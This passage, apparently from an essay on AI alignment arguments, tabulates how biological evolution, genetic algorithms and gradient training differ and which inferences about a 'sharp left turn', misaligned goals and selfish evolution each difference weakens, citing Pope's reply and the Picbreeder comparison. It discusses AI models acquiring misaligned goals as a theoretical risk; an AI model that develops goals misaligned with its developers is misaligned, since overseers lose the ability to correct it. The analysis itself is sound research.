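The table lists the differences that most of these disputes depend on. The last column gives the inferences that weaken when someone applies evidence from biological evolution to gradient training.

| Feature | Biological evolution | Genetic algorithm | Gradient training | Inference weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit changed | A genome, which builds a brain that then learns | A genotype, often the solution itself | The network's weights, including everything it has learned | Sharp left turn; to a lesser extent, misaligned goals |
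| Feedback per step | Survival and number of offspring, over a lifetime | Usually one score per candidate | A slope for every weight | Misaligned goals, where the training data can reveal the mismatch |
| Inheritance | Genes; learned behaviour only through culture | The genotype, with mutation and often crossover | All the weights from the previous step | Sharp left turn during training |
| Who sets the goal | Nobody | The programmer | The developers, through the data and the measure of error | Misaligned goals, if developers notice mistakes; selfish evolution, while people control copying |

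Whether a genetic algorithm is more like biological evolution or gradient training depends on what it evolves. If it evolves a network's weights directly, it changes what gradient training changes, and its offspring inherit whatever the network has learned. Pope's reply would apply to it almost as well. But if it evolves a learning rule, and each new network must learn from the beginning, it resembles biological evolution in the respects that matter to his argument.

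The row on inheritance also depends on what one counts as part of the system. *Instrumental succession* compares training language models on human text to *Lamarckian* inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. People's habits of expression enter the training data in proportion to how often they use them, and the model starts out with those habits. A new model trained on such text therefore inherits a large part of human culture, even if its weights start at random values. This further weakens the comparison with early humans, who had to build their culture from almost nothing.

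None of these differences weakens the inference from Picbreeder much. Kumar and colleagues compared the networks directly, so their result doesn't depend on whether training resembles natural selection. Whether the search has a fixed target seems to matter most in their comparison, and genetic algorithms and gradient descent usually both have one.
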